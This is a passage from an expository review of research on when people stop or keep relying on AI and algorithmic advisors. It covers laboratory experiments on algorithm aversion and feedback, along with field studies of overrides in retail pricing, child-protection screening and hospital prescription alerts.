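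Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) tested this in an online experiment and in more than 160 million ratings from Amazon, Yelp, Goodreads and Weedmaps, a site for cannabis products. With so many ratings, chance is unlikely to explain the patterns. But a product with a low average and few ratings may simply be bad, so the experiment is needed to help establish the cause.

### Why the effect is sometimes hard to produce

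Rich and Gureckis acknowledge that the original hot stove effect, with a single risky option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory, and cite Biele, Erev and Ert's experiments with changing payoffs as one example. The bean and bee tasks produce the effect more easily, but their outcomes are fixed. A good bean is good every time, and players make mistakes because they confuse similar beans or learn the wrong rule. These experiments are strong evidence that avoidance keeps a false belief from being corrected, but weaker evidence about how often an unlucky failure by a usually reliable advisor will create one.

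The difficulty arises partly because people explore more than simple models assume. In the first quarter of the bee experiment, people with selective feedback harvested more often than people with full feedback, even though each sting took away five times what a success earned. They apparently understood that they had to try a hive to learn about it. By the end, they were harvesting from friendly bees less often than the full-feedback group, so the early exploration helped but did not last long enough.

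In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik gave adults, preschoolers and children in their first years of school a task with a learning trap. The children explored more than the adults and learned the true structure of the task better, although exploring can lead to greater losses. Liquin and Gopnik note that adults also explore when the situation calls for it. Whether adults fall into the trap therefore probably depends on their goals as well as their ability to learn. An overseer whose job is to prevent errors has less reason to explore than someone playing a game.

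People also risk little by retrying an option in the laboratory. A bad bean loses a few points and a sting costs 10 cents, whereas the reviewer lost an afternoon to the double payment. People who risk more should retry less, which is consistent with the bean experiment with unequal payoffs, where students tried fewer beans when failures lost them more points. Laboratory experiments therefore probably understate how long distrust would last at work. But they may also overstate it, because a game ends after an hour or so, while an overseer may have years to try again.

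The effects are moderate. Selective feedback lowered the beekeepers' accuracy by ten percentage points. Fetchenhauer and Dunning had 120 participants in three groups, so only about 40 people per group if the groups were equal. The bean and bee results are more dependable than the trust result because each comes from several experiments, although the same few researchers ran most of them.

Distrust may also do harm that an average estimate doesn't capture. Carter and Weber (2010) describe the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi's theory that people who trust more take more social risks, get cheated more often, and so become better at recognising cheats. If that also holds for tools, a reviewer who stops using an AI system will stop learning which invoices it can't handle, and will be less able to catch its mistakes if the department later makes everyone use it.

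## Do people stop relying on AI advisors after errors, and do they come back?

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Its five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, tested whether people avoid a statistical model because they have seen it make mistakes.

In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used real application data to predict how past students had ranked among their classmates, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions, each with the true result. A second group made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten students would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

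The model predicted more accurately than people in every study. People's predictions had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the business school task, and 90% to 97% more when ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied whether participants saw the model perform, those who had seen it were less likely to choose it. Of the participants who saw both human and model predictions, 83% saw the model do better, but the group as a whole still chose it less often than participants who had never seen it perform. Seeing the model perform also made participants less likely to choose it over another participant's predictions, so attachment to their own work can't fully explain the effect.

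These studies show that people stop relying on a model after seeing it make errors, but not whether they come back. Participants decided once whether to use the model for all the predictions that counted, and they got no feedback while making those predictions. Anyone who had rejected the model therefore could not see that it was doing well and return to it.

The participants' own estimates also complicate the result. In the first study, a prediction earned $1 if it fell within 5 percentiles of the truth, so average earnings show how often the model and the participants actually came that close.

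| Share of predictions within 5 percentiles | Model | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by the control group | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Estimate after watching only the model | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Estimate after seeing both | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| Actual share | 17.8% | 13.8% |

People who had watched only the model had a more accurate opinion of it than the control group did, but they made worse choices, relying on the model too little. They had corrected much, though not all, of their overestimate of the model, but little of their overestimate of themselves.

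### Where reliance starts

People who have not yet seen an algorithm fail often prefer it to a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that this was true of the control groups in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies. In their own experiments, participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. All received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

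Logg and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first guess towards the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 50%. When participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, they gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 45% and other people's advice 30%. The figures were 37% and 21% for predicting the popularity of songs, and 38% and 26% for predicting romantic attraction. The 119 researchers who tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected participants to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's.

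The preference for the algorithm was weaker when people had to choose between it and their own judgement. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. These findings matter for oversight because many overseers are experts who compare a system's judgement with their own.

None of this shows what happens after a failure, because participants had no record of the advisor's performance. It does suggest that many people will try an AI advisor at least once, which they must do before they can have an unlucky first experience with it.

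### Repeated advice with the truth shown each time

Later experiments followed people over several rounds. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024, first released in 2021), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first judged 12 couples alone, two of them for practice. They then went through the same couples again, saw an AI system's prediction for each, and could revise their answers. In half of the experimental conditions, they also saw the actual outcome after each couple.

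Participants who learned the outcomes relied on the AI more than those who did not. Explanations of how the AI reached its predictions made no robust difference. But when people followed the AI and then learned that their first guess had been closer, they relied on it much less for later couples and often moved their answers away from its advice. Seeing outcomes can therefore raise average reliance on a good advisor while driving some people away for a time.

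Leffrang, Bösch and Müller studied recovery directly in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023). Their 87 participants managed flood defences and forecast a river's water level in each of ten rounds, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Both advisors gave the same ten forecasts. The first forecast was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good.

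After the bad forecast, participants did not reduce their use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight they gave the algorithm grew by 28 percentage points more than the weight they gave the expert, or by 32 points after adjusting for their initial expectations. Only the adjusted figure is statistically significant by the usual standard, and it is based on 76 people.

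Two features of the experiment made recovery easy. Each forecast came with the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, which would have helped participants recognise the first failure as unusual. Participants also saw the advice and the true water level in every round, even if they had ignored the advice. With this full feedback, the accounts reviewer in the worked example also comes back. The recovery is therefore consistent with the hot stove effect, but it can't show whether people would also have recovered if ignoring the advisor had hidden its later successes.

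### Preferring the advisor that usually wins

Experience can also teach people to prefer the wrong advisor. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five preregistered studies with 1,351 participants, who earned more if they chose well. In the first, people with experience of a choice between lotteries tended to advise others to pick the lottery that usually paid more, even when its average payoff was lower.

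The other four studies paired this human advice with advice from an algorithm. Participants chose repeatedly between lotteries whose odds they did not know. Some algorithms recommended the lottery with the higher average payoff, and others recommended the one that was better most of the time. Participants learned to prefer whichever advisor, human or algorithm, recommended the option that usually won, and this often overturned their initial preference. The pattern depended on how easily they could tell which advisor was better most of the time.

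Suppose an AI system saves the accounts reviewer five minutes on each of 95 invoices in a hundred but adds three hours of repairs on each of the other five. Overall, it loses about seven hours per hundred invoices compared with working by hand. A reviewer who judges it by how often it saves time will still keep it. The same reviewer would reject a slower, more careful system that lost five minutes on each of 95 invoices and saved three hours on each of the other five, although it would save about seven hours overall.

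A reviewer who saw every result could still develop this kind of distrust by counting wins instead of adding up hours. An audit that reported only the percentage of correct verdicts would not correct this mistake. The distrust also does not depend on a dislike of machines, since participants learned to prefer an algorithm that usually won as readily as they learned to prefer a human who did.

People don't always stop relying on an algorithm after a disappointing result. In *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer let participants delegate lottery choices to an algorithm over several rounds. Most participants kept to their first decision about whether to delegate. A payoff of zero made them more likely to stop delegating to an algorithm designed to match their personal preferences, but not to one that maximised the average payoff. A lottery worth choosing can still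 pay zero through bad luck, so a zero is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, and participants who stayed with the second algorithm were reacting sensibly.

### When people never learn the truth

In four preregistered experiments that Jones and colleagues published in November 2026, missing feedback led participants to overtrust an AI assistant. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with the assistant and could change their answers. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, both since superseded.

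In the first four conversations, the assistant established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it argued against each participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often it changed the participant's mind.

The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the final question was one the participant was unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. Its final question was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, so the assistant was always wrong about it.

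| How often the assistant changed people's minds in the final conversation | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure participants who learned the truth each time | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure participants who never learned it | 90% | 89% |
| Confident participants who learned the truth each time | 67% | 21% |
| Confident participants who never learned it | 38% | 48% |

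When people got no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The 10-point gap in the bottom row could be due to chance. The third experiment is the most convincing because random assignment rules out the possibility that the feedback groups contained different kinds of people.

Participants without feedback still noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. But they did not rely on it any less later. In the second experiment, participants also rated an assistant that was always wrong as mistaken a little more often than one that was always right, but then followed both equally.

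Participants started out trusting and stayed that way. In the fourth experiment, where some advisors were other participants, people sided with the AI in 83% of first disagreements and with the human advisors in 50%. Players in the trust game with strangers, by contrast, started out pessimistic and stayed pessimistic when they got no feedback. If people never learn the outcomes, whether they keep trusting too much or too little depends on their initial opinion, which seems to be high for conversational AI.

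This overtrust is compatible with the hot stove effect, because participants did not learn whether the assistant was right by relying on it. They also could not avoid it, since each of them had all five conversations.

Feedback also made people more likely to follow wrong advice. Among confident participants, 67% abandoned a correct answer on the advice of the assistant with a perfect record if they had learned about that record, compared with 38% if they had not. The informed participants' greater reliance was reasonable given what they had seen, but it made the assistant's first error more damaging.

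### How few experiments could show learning

Most experiments on AI advice could not have detected any of these effects because they didn't tell participants how their decisions had turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Lai and colleagues of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, of which only six (5%) gave participants this feedback.

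Berger and colleagues then recoded a different set of 74 studies from a recent meta-analysis. A typical study had a single session, 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback. Ten included feedback in at least some conditions, but only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from task to task. None of the 74 varied feedback experimentally. The experiments by Ahn and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues are unusual because they did.

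Much of the evidence for both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation therefore concerns first impressions. A study without feedback can find that people rely on an AI too little or too much, but it can't show whether experience would correct the mistake. Repeating the task without feedback doesn't solve this problem. The 377 participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* received AI advice in 160 rounds without feedback. When the researchers analyzed different rounds separately, they found the same broad patterns in how participants' beliefs responded to the advice.

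The few studies with feedback are limited in a different way. They usually show the AI's advice and the right answer whatever the participant does, so people who avoid the AI still see how well it performs. Berger and colleagues obtained task-by-task data for three studies and found that people came to rely more on a better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals. This is encouraging for employers who can provide such signals, but it is little evidence about an overseer who has stopped using a system and no longer sees how it performs.

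### Three explanations of withdrawal

An overseer might stop using a reliable AI system after an error and still be avoiding it months later. One explanation is that the overseer would change their mind if they saw how well the system was doing, but they don't see this because they avoid it. Another is that people judge a machine's errors more harshly than the same errors by a person. A third is that the error is real evidence about the system, and the overseer has drawn a sensible conclusion from it.

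These explanations can all be true of the same person. A short record may justify the accounts reviewer's first decision to drop the system, while lost information explains why the reviewer never returns. Harsher judgement would make the reviewer more likely to drop the system and slower to return to it. An experiment therefore has to measure leaving and returning separately, and Dietvorst and colleagues measured only leaving.

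Lost information cannot explain the behaviour of participants who saw both sets of predictions, because nothing was hidden from them before they chose. Their behaviour is also somewhat hard to explain as justified updating. People in the control groups tended to favour the model, and most of those who saw both sets had just seen it make better predictions, so the evidence should have made them favour it more.

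Justified updating could still explain the results of the business school task. The control group expected the model's forecasts to be within 5 percentiles of the right answer more often than their own, by 9.5 percentage points. Participants who had seen both perform put the model's lead at 5.1 points, closer to the true lead of 4. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. If people want an algorithm to be better by some margin before they give up their own judgement, learning that its lead is small could be enough to put them off.

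That argument does not work for the airline task, where the model was much more accurate than people. In the larger of the two airline studies, with 1,036 participants, people who saw both their own predictions and the model's missed by an average of 8.3 places, while the model missed by 4.4. They later estimated their own average error almost exactly right, at 8.3, but put the model's at 6.5. The control group, which had seen no predictions, guessed 5.1 for the model. Seeing the model perform made people think it was less accurate than it was, which fits the idea that they judged its errors more harshly than their own. A few very high guesses could have raised the average estimate for the model, though the same would apply to people's estimates of themselves.

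Another measure from that study shows no such asymmetry. The control group expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 16.7. People who had watched the model expected 15.2 from it, and people who had made their own predictions expected 8.4 from themselves, about half the control group's estimate in each case. These estimates were still too high, since the true numbers were about 6 and 2. The estimate for the model fell more in absolute terms because it started higher, as would happen with a learner who treated both kinds of error alike.

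Most later studies have not found that people judge AI advisors more harshly than human ones for the same error. Leffrang and colleagues found that, after identical bad advice, reliance on the algorithm fell no more than reliance on the expert. Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, asked 212 people to imagine decisions about plane tickets, a winter coat and shares that turned out badly. Some imagined that they had followed wrong advice, and the rest imagined that they had rejected correct advice. Participants were more willing overall to use a human expert again, but wrong advice did not reduce their willingness more for an AI than for a human, as had been predicted. Because the losses were imagined, the study is weak evidence about how people react to real ones. Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, tested the idea on 221,000 real decisions about insulin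 doses and found the opposite of what Dietvorst and colleagues had proposed.

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, all participants received feedback. The AI changed people's minds 90% of the time after four right answers but only 55% of the time after two right and two wrong. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%. At first, this seems to suggest that people judge an AI's errors more harshly than a human's, because the AI's influence fell much further.

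But the AI started out more persuasive, and even after two errors it was about as persuasive as a human with a perfect record. Participants were also not told whether their advisor was an AI or a human. Nearly all of those talking to the AI guessed correctly, but 53% of those talking to a human thought it was an AI. Among those talking to a human, this belief made little difference to how persuaded they were. The human advisors may have been less able to argue well for a correct answer, since they had often got the question wrong themselves.

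### An AI that people had to ask

*Metacognitive Bandits* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues) reports the experiment closest to the hot stove effect. In each of 240 trials, participants saw a cloud of moving dots and judged whether most were moving left or right. After answering and rating their confidence, they could ask an AI for advice and change their answer. They always learned whether their final answer was right, but they saw the AI's recommendation only if they asked for it.

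The AI was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for participants' first answers, so asking for its advice would have helped. Yet participants asked less often as the experiment went on. Some stopped after only a few trials, while others kept asking to the end.

Kumar and colleagues explain this with a model in which people compare an optimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy with an optimistic estimate of their own. Each estimate is the value that the person thinks the true accuracy has only a 10% chance of exceeding. It is high when the person knows little about that option, which encourages them to try it. The model subtracts 10 percentage points from the estimate for the AI to account for the trouble of asking. In a 2021 paper, *Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits*, the team proposed the same kind of model as an explanation of algorithm aversion.

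In an example calculated for this text, one early error is usually enough to make such a person stop asking the AI. Suppose they know that they are right 69% of the time and initially consider every level of accuracy equally likely for the AI. Their optimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy is 90%, or 80% after a 10-point penalty for asking, so they ask. If the AI is wrong the first time, the estimate falls to 68%, or 58% after the penalty, and they will usually stop. An AI that is right 81% of the time would be wrong the first time for about one in five people. If the AI is right once before its first error, the estimate after the penalty is 70%, which is just enough to keep them asking.

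The same calculation suggests why people might start asking the AI again. On a hard picture, a person may think they have only a 55% chance of being right, so an AI they believe is right 58% of the time is worth asking. Participants did ask more often when they were less confident. An overseer who sometimes faces very difficult cases may therefore retry a system they have given up on for routine ones. But the results could make the system seem less reliable than it is on routine cases if the overseer forgets that these cases were hard. The AI in this experiment was right on 69% of the harder pictures and 93% of the easier ones.

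The results are consistent with lost information but do not establish it. People may have stopped asking because it took time, they were bored or they had become more confident in their own eyesight. Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the data only in broad outline. Most importantly, they describe no group that could see the AI's recommendations without asking for them.

### The experiment that would tell the explanations apart

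A decisive experiment would use an AI advisor with a controlled accuracy of, say, 90% and a task that participants get right 75% of the time on their own. In each of 100 or more rounds, participants would choose whether to use the advisor. Half would get selective feedback and the other half full feedback.

To study recovery, the researchers would make the advisor fail in the first round for everyone. If participants followed the accounts reviewer's rule, all of them in both groups would stop using the advisor immediately. Under full feedback they would return after five more rounds on average, and under selective feedback they would stay away. A large difference in return between the groups would be strong evidence for lost information.

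Testing whether people judge AI more harshly than human experts requires a second comparison, in which half of each group believes that the same advisor is a human expert. If people count an AI's failure twice, they need an average of 20 rounds of full feedback to overcome a first-round failure, instead of five. A hundred rounds would be enough to tell whether people return slowly or not at all. Participants would have to believe the labels, and the human advisors in Jones and colleagues' experiment show that they may not.

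To test whether participants overreact to errors, the researchers need to know what participants ought to believe about the advisor. They could show some participants a record of 900 correct answers out of 1,000 before the first round. One more failure should then lower an estimate that weighs every answer equally only from 90% to 89.9%, so anyone who stopped using the advisor because of it would be overreacting. The researchers could ask the other participants to estimate the advisor's accuracy before and after each error, then compare the change with what the evidence supports. They would also need a group whose advisor was right only 60% of the time. Under full feedback, those participants should leave and stay away. If they did, it would show that people return because of the advisor's quality and not because they have forgotten the error.

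If 30% of people were still avoiding the good advisor at the end under selective feedback and 20% under full feedback, the experiment would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

No published study appears to have compared selective with full feedback on an AI advisor. Fetchenhauer and Dunning made that comparison, but they studied trust in strangers. Ahn and colleagues and Jones and colleagues compared feedback with no feedback, and their participants saw the AI's advice every time. Kumar and colleagues gave people selective feedback over many rounds but had no full-feedback group.

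Their task would be an easy place to start. Participants who answer without asking the AI already learn which way the dots were moving. Also showing half the participants the answer the AI would have given, "left" or "right", would give them full feedback without changing anything else about the task.

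## What do deployed decision aids show?

Retailers, hospitals and public agencies have years of records on how their staff respond to decision aids, systems that recommend an action and leave the choice to a person. These organizations did not collect the records to compare selective with full feedback. But the staff's decisions put real money or patients at risk, and many staff use the same aid for months or years, long enough for mistaken distrust to persist or fade.

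### Three tests for field data

One possible explanation, which might be called the sampling account, is that distrust lasts because people who use an aid less also learn less about its performance. If so, people should override an aid more often after a bad experience of their own, and this increase should last longest among those who then use the aid least. Overrides should also become less frequent when an employer provides full feedback.

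Measuring the effect of full feedback would be the most informative, because the other patterns could have other causes. People could override an aid more after a bad experience because the aid is poor and their doubts are sensible. People who dislike an aid for other reasons will also tend to use it least and distrust it longest.

A high override rate can mean that reviewers distrust a good system or that they are catching a poor system's errors. Suppose the staff of an accounts department override an AI system on a third of invoices. A third of the reviewers may have given up on a good system after an early failure, as in the worked example, while the others always follow it. Or the system may be poor, and every reviewer may override it only on the third of invoices it gets wrong. The department needs more feedback in the first case and a better system in the second.

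### What would the rejected advice have achieved?

Like the accounts reviewer, researchers who study overrides usually can't see what would have happened if people had followed the advice they rejected. Comparing the advice people followed with the advice they rejected doesn't solve this, because people choose which advice to reject and may reject it mainly in the hardest cases.

*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) describes an experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha that avoided this problem. An American car-parts retailer used an algorithm to pick out products that weren't worth their shelf space, based on car registrations, weather and product histories. The company's buyers could override the algorithm and keep a product, and they did so more than half the time. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the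 buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

The stores that ignored the overrides showed what following the algorithm would have earned. They were selected at random, so they were unlikely to differ from the rest in other important ways. The stores that honoured the overrides made 5.77% less profit, so on average the buyers relied on the algorithm too little.

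The experiment measured what the overrides cost, but not why the buyers made them. The buyers' feedback also differed from the accounts reviewer's. When the algorithm advised removing a product, buyers could see whether it sold only if they kept it. Following the advice therefore hid the algorithm's mistakes, which would tend to protect trust in it.

Even the visible results came slowly, because retailers in this business sell their stock only about once a year. Suppose a part worth stocking sells once a year on average in a given store, and a part not worth stocking sells once every three years. If sales are random, 37% of the good parts won't sell in a year, and 28% of the poor ones will sell at least once. Buyers could learn much more by pooling results from hundreds of stores, but they still wouldn't see what another product would have earned in the same space.

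The retailer could use this experiment to test the sampling account by showing buyers the results from both groups of stores. If missing information kept them from trusting the algorithm, they should then override it less on the products where it did better.

### When people know something the system doesn't

The buyers' overrides raised profit by more than 23% for products new to the market. Their overall effect was negative because most car parts are for older products, where the algorithm did better.

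New products have no sales history for an algorithm to use, but the buyers could learn about demand from the manufacturers. While a car is under warranty, dealers replace its parts and order them directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers' staff know early which parts are selling. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned from interviews that buyers often talked to these staff. The retailer would have done best to accept the buyers' overrides on new products and ignore them on the rest.

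Human judgement did better still in a later experiment at a spare-parts chain. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found that letting merchants change the forecasts that go into an inventory algorithm raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. The sample included 24 merchants and 17,476 products, of which only 521 were in their growth stage, so new products alone are unlikely to explain the gain. The researchers also found that better forecasts did not necessarily bring higher profits, so a merchant who judged the algorithm by its forecasting errors could misjudge how useful it was.

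The two experiments show that overriding an algorithm can lose money in one arrangement and make money in another. They don't prove that changing an algorithm's inputs works better than rejecting its recommendations, because the staff were making different decisions. In two field experiments on pricing, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that human interventions varied widely in quality and could reduce profit, especially those the researchers had predicted would do badly. An employer who can make such predictions could ask for a second opinion on the doubtful overrides and let the others through.

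Staff may also have goals that the system leaves out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010) covers 19,417 combinations of item and store at a supermarket chain where managers consistently changed the automatic orders. It suggests that managers may do this when their incentives differ from the system's aim of minimising costs, or when they think its orders are poor. More information about results would not resolve a disagreement about which results are good.

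### Old habits at Zara

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied a pricing aid at the fashion chain Zara. Each week during an end-of-season sale, the aid recommended prices for groups of garments in each country, and a country manager made the final pricing decision. A pilot in two countries in 2008 had raised sale revenue by 5.8%. Since the managers' pay depended on revenue, Zara expected them to follow the aid willingly.

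Many Zara managers didn't follow the decision aid's price recommendations. In the winter sale of 2010, which covered 56 countries, managers accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in franchises. Managers often cut a price when the aid recommended leaving it alone. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut that managers chose was 19.9%.

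These choices resembled the managers' old method. Before they had the aid, they cut prices when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, or when they wanted to merge two price groups so they had fewer prices to set. In countries with Zara-owned shops, each extra week the stock would take to sell raised the chance of an override by 0.9 percentage points, and each extra price group raised it by 2.6 points. Franchise managers responded to stock in much the same way, but were slightly less likely to override when they had more prices to set.

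Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the overrides to attachment to the old method, and did not study whether the aid's errors provoked them. Missing information could still help explain why managers kept overriding the aid. They saw sales at the prices they chose and a forecast of revenue at the recommended prices, but never the revenue the recommended prices would have earned.

Zara tried to change this behaviour in two steps. In 2011, it started showing managers their revenue as a share of what the stock would have brought in at full price, which had no significant effect. In 2012, it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers' acceptance rose by about 9.5 points relative to managers of Zara-owned shops. Acceptance rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations and fell by 4.7 points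 among the quarter who had accepted the most. Some of this difference may be chance, since people with an unusually low or high figure in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

The result is weaker support for the sampling account than it appears, because last year's figure came from the prices managers had actually set. A franchise manager who had rejected the aid in both years would still not know what the aid's prices would have earned. The comparison is also imperfect because Zara made the changes everywhere at once, and the managers of its own shops had helped to design them.

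Compulsory use may have helped managers accept the aid. Managers of Zara-owned shops had to use it, although they could override it, while franchise managers could ignore it. The sampling account predicts lower acceptance among franchise managers, which is what Zara found. But the managers of Zara-owned shops also worked together at headquarters and could learn from one another, which could also explain the difference. In the simplest analysis, each earlier sale with the aid was associated with 1.3 points more acceptance. That estimate rises to at least 27 points once the analysis accounts for differences between countries and between sales, so it's too unstable to show whether use built trust.

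More information about an algorithm can also lead to more overrides. At the fashion group Tapestry, staff decided how many items to send to each shop with help from one of two algorithms. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* reports that they accepted more advice from the one they could not inspect. Staff who could see how an algorithm worked sometimes found what they took to be faults and overruled it. Those with the opaque algorithm knew colleagues had developed and tested it. This fits an explanation based on people's confidence in their own diagnosis better than it fits the sampling account. It does not contradict the sampling account, because seeing an algorithm's reasoning is different from seeing its results.

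### Correcting wrong scores on child-protection calls

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the estimated risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

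Workers investigated only 66% of the calls that the tool marked as mandatory. This doesn't necessarily show distrust, because a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Workers investigated only 57% of the calls that were marked by mistake. They also caught scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest.

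The workers could do this because they heard the calls and could look up the families' records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started later would do as well.

The missing-outcome problem is serious here, because nobody investigates a closed call and a randomized experiment with children's safety would be unethical. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead recalculated the scores without the fault and compared workers' decisions with the corrected scores. They also found that, among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators decided on services for the family in more than half of the calls whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

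This is good evidence for the overrides that led to an investigation. But when a worker overrode the tool by closing a call, no investigation followed to check the decision against. The corrected score is a weaker check because it is still only the algorithm's estimate.

As a group, the workers kept using the tool despite its faulty scores. They investigated 58% of high-risk calls before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards, an increase that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as persistent. But most displayed scores were correct or nearly so, and the workers may not have known which ones were wrong. A few workers could also have stopped paying attention to the tool without this showing in the group figures.

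Workers saw the tool's judgement every time but could confirm it only by acting, as in de Véricourt and Gurkan's biopsy model. Selective feedback here can mislead people about a tool even if they don't avoid it. So even if acceptance had fallen, that alone would not have supported the sampling account.

People can also override a tool for reasons largely unrelated to its record. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Reporting the accuracy of the scores might not change this disparity.

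### Hospital alerts that deserve to be ignored

Hospital software warns doctors about possible problems with a prescription, such as a recorded allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates ranging from 46.2% to 96.2%.

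In many of these studies, experts checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' records. They judged from none to all of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert. The override rate alone doesn't measure whether doctors were right to dismiss the alerts. In a study of outpatient care by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, doctors dismissed 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. Experts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

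Even prescribers who override alerts very often may usually be right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care, where doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% appropriate. The remaining overrides put patients at risk of problems such as sharp falls in blood pressure.

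Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert for hospital admissions that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the patient's record. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment after they had already completed one, so a nurse who learns to dismiss it is judging it correctly.

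Doctors also know things about patients that the software does not use. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports on 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such drugs before. The figures imply that they overrode only 4% of the others (37 of 949). The difference suggests that doctors were using the patient's history rather than rejecting alerts indiscriminately, although having taken a drug before doesn't make it safe. Doctors also overrode fewer alerts for patients whose genes slowed the breakdown most.

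The override rate for these alerts was 40% in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024, with no significant trend. If doctors had grown more distrustful of the alerts, the rate should have risen. This is only indirect evidence, because the average could also stay stable if some doctors gave up on the alerts while others came to trust them.

Override rates also depend on the type of alert. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they applied to, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1.0%. Together, the three types stopped about a third. Changing some reminders into warnings could raise that figure even if doctors' beliefs about the software stayed the same.

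Five studies in the review by Poly and colleagues looked at harm from drugs, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. Doctors' feedback about drug alerts again differs from the accounts reviewer's, because a doctor who dismisses an alert can see how the patient does on the drug, while one who accepts it never learns whether the drug would have caused harm.

The outcomes doctors see after dismissing a good alert can undermine their trust in it. Suppose a combination of drugs harms 2 patients in 100, which is enough to make avoiding it worthwhile. A doctor who dismisses the alert for 20 patients has a 67% chance of seeing no harm (0.98²⁰), so most doctors who did this would see no sign that the alert was right. A few more uneventful cases would probably strengthen their distrust. To correct it, a hospital would have to report results from thousands of patients.

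Workload and repetition are two further explanations. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between doctors who have too much information to process and doctors who stop responding because they have seen the same alert so often. Either problem could lead a doctor to dismiss a correct alert without judging its reliability.

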